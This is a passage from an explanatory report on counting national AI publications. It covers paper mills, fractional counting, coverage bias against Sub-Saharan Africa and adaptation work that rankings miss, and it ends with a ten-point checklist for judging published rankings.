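Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on author lists. Their customers usually need articles in journals that their employers recognise, so limiting the count to Scopus or Web of Science won't reliably exclude these papers. A fake paper may have a more complete bibliographic record than a genuine one in a local journal, with a DOI, an English abstract and a recognised university. AI writing tools have made fake papers cheaper to produce. The share of AI publications that come from paper mills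 is uncertain and may vary a good deal between countries.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses fractional counting because growing co-authorship inflates simple totals. Full counting credits a joint paper once to each country involved, so if the average number of countries per paper rises from 1.2 to 1.5, the world total rises by 25% even if the number of papers stays the same.

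Analysts can repeat the comparison without retracted papers or journals that a major database has dropped for poor conduct. Journals often take years to retract papers, so recent counts need a warning even after this check. If one or two journals account for most of a country's sudden growth, a sample of their articles is worth reading.

These rules must apply to every country. Removing unfamiliar journals from Indonesia or Nigeria just because they look weak would bring back the coverage error the analyst set out to correct. Researchers in rich countries can inflate their counts too, for example by splitting results across several papers or adding authors who contributed little.

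### Whether these measures define research too narrowly

The evidence strongly suggests that better coverage would change the size of Sub-Saharan Africa's gap without reversing it, because even pessimistic corrections leave most of the gap in place. This claim is less useful for LMICs as a group, since China and India each already have more AI publications than the United States in the Stanford count.

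A more basic objection is that the measures reflect what rich countries do. The World Bank separates innovation, which includes publications, patents and notable models, from adaptation, such as adjusting an existing model to a local language or a government service, and its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that adaptation will bring developing countries the largest benefits. If so, the usual rankings give little credit for the AI work that benefits those countries most.

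Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck cite an argument that commercial publishers in rich countries promoted their journal indexes as marks of quality, that universities then rewarded work in "international" journals, and that long-established African journals lost standing. By this account, a country's low publication count is partly a result of earlier counts.

The countries that dominate a field can also influence its standards. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI. The first author was in the United States for 48.7% of them, and for 58.3% of those on general definitions and methods, which other researchers apply to medicine or language models. Shrestha and colleagues worry that such methods may fail in other countries. Direct eye contact, for example, often suggests confidence in Western countries but can seem disrespectful in Japan, so a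 system that judged job interviews by it could treat Japanese applicants unfairly. The study drew on Scopus and similar databases, and the papers they miss may make authorship look somewhat more concentrated than it is.

A wider definition of research that included adapting models would not necessarily narrow the gap, because companies and universities in rich countries adapt models too. Adaptation also leaves fewer public records than papers do. A hospital in Accra that adjusts a model to its own scans, for example, may publish nothing. Counting every organisation that uses AI would include that hospital, but it would no longer measure research.

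A practical compromise is to count public datasets and adapted models for local languages and report them separately from papers. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, could supply some of the data. The download figures in Stanford HAI's report cover only the 200 most popular models each week, so they would exclude a Hausa model with 300 users. An analyst would need to search all uploads by language and then find out where the developers work.

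The two positions are compatible, because Sub-Saharan Africa can lack computers and researchers and still do valuable work that the rankings leave out. A government deciding whether to buy computers needs evidence on how scarce they are, while one deciding which local projects to support needs evidence on how valuable that work is.

### A checklist for reading a published ranking

1. Does the ranking's topic match its claim? Papers at three conferences can't show how many AI researchers a country has.
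2. Which database did the analyst use, and when? An update can add or remove thousands of papers.
3. Which languages and venues does the count include? "English-language" may describe only the abstract.
4. How did the analyst identify AI papers? Look for a test on papers from the countries in the ranking.
5. What happened to papers with no known country? Leaving them in the total lowers every country's share.
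6. How did countries share credit for joint papers? Full and fractional counts are not comparable.
7. Are China and India separate from other LMICs, and do all years use the same income groups?
8. Do countries change places under another reasonable method? If the analyst didn't check, treat close ranks as ties.
9. Did the analyst look for retracted papers and sudden growth in a few journals?
10. Does the text treat a low count as proof of low ability? That conclusion needs separate evidence on researchers, money and computing power.
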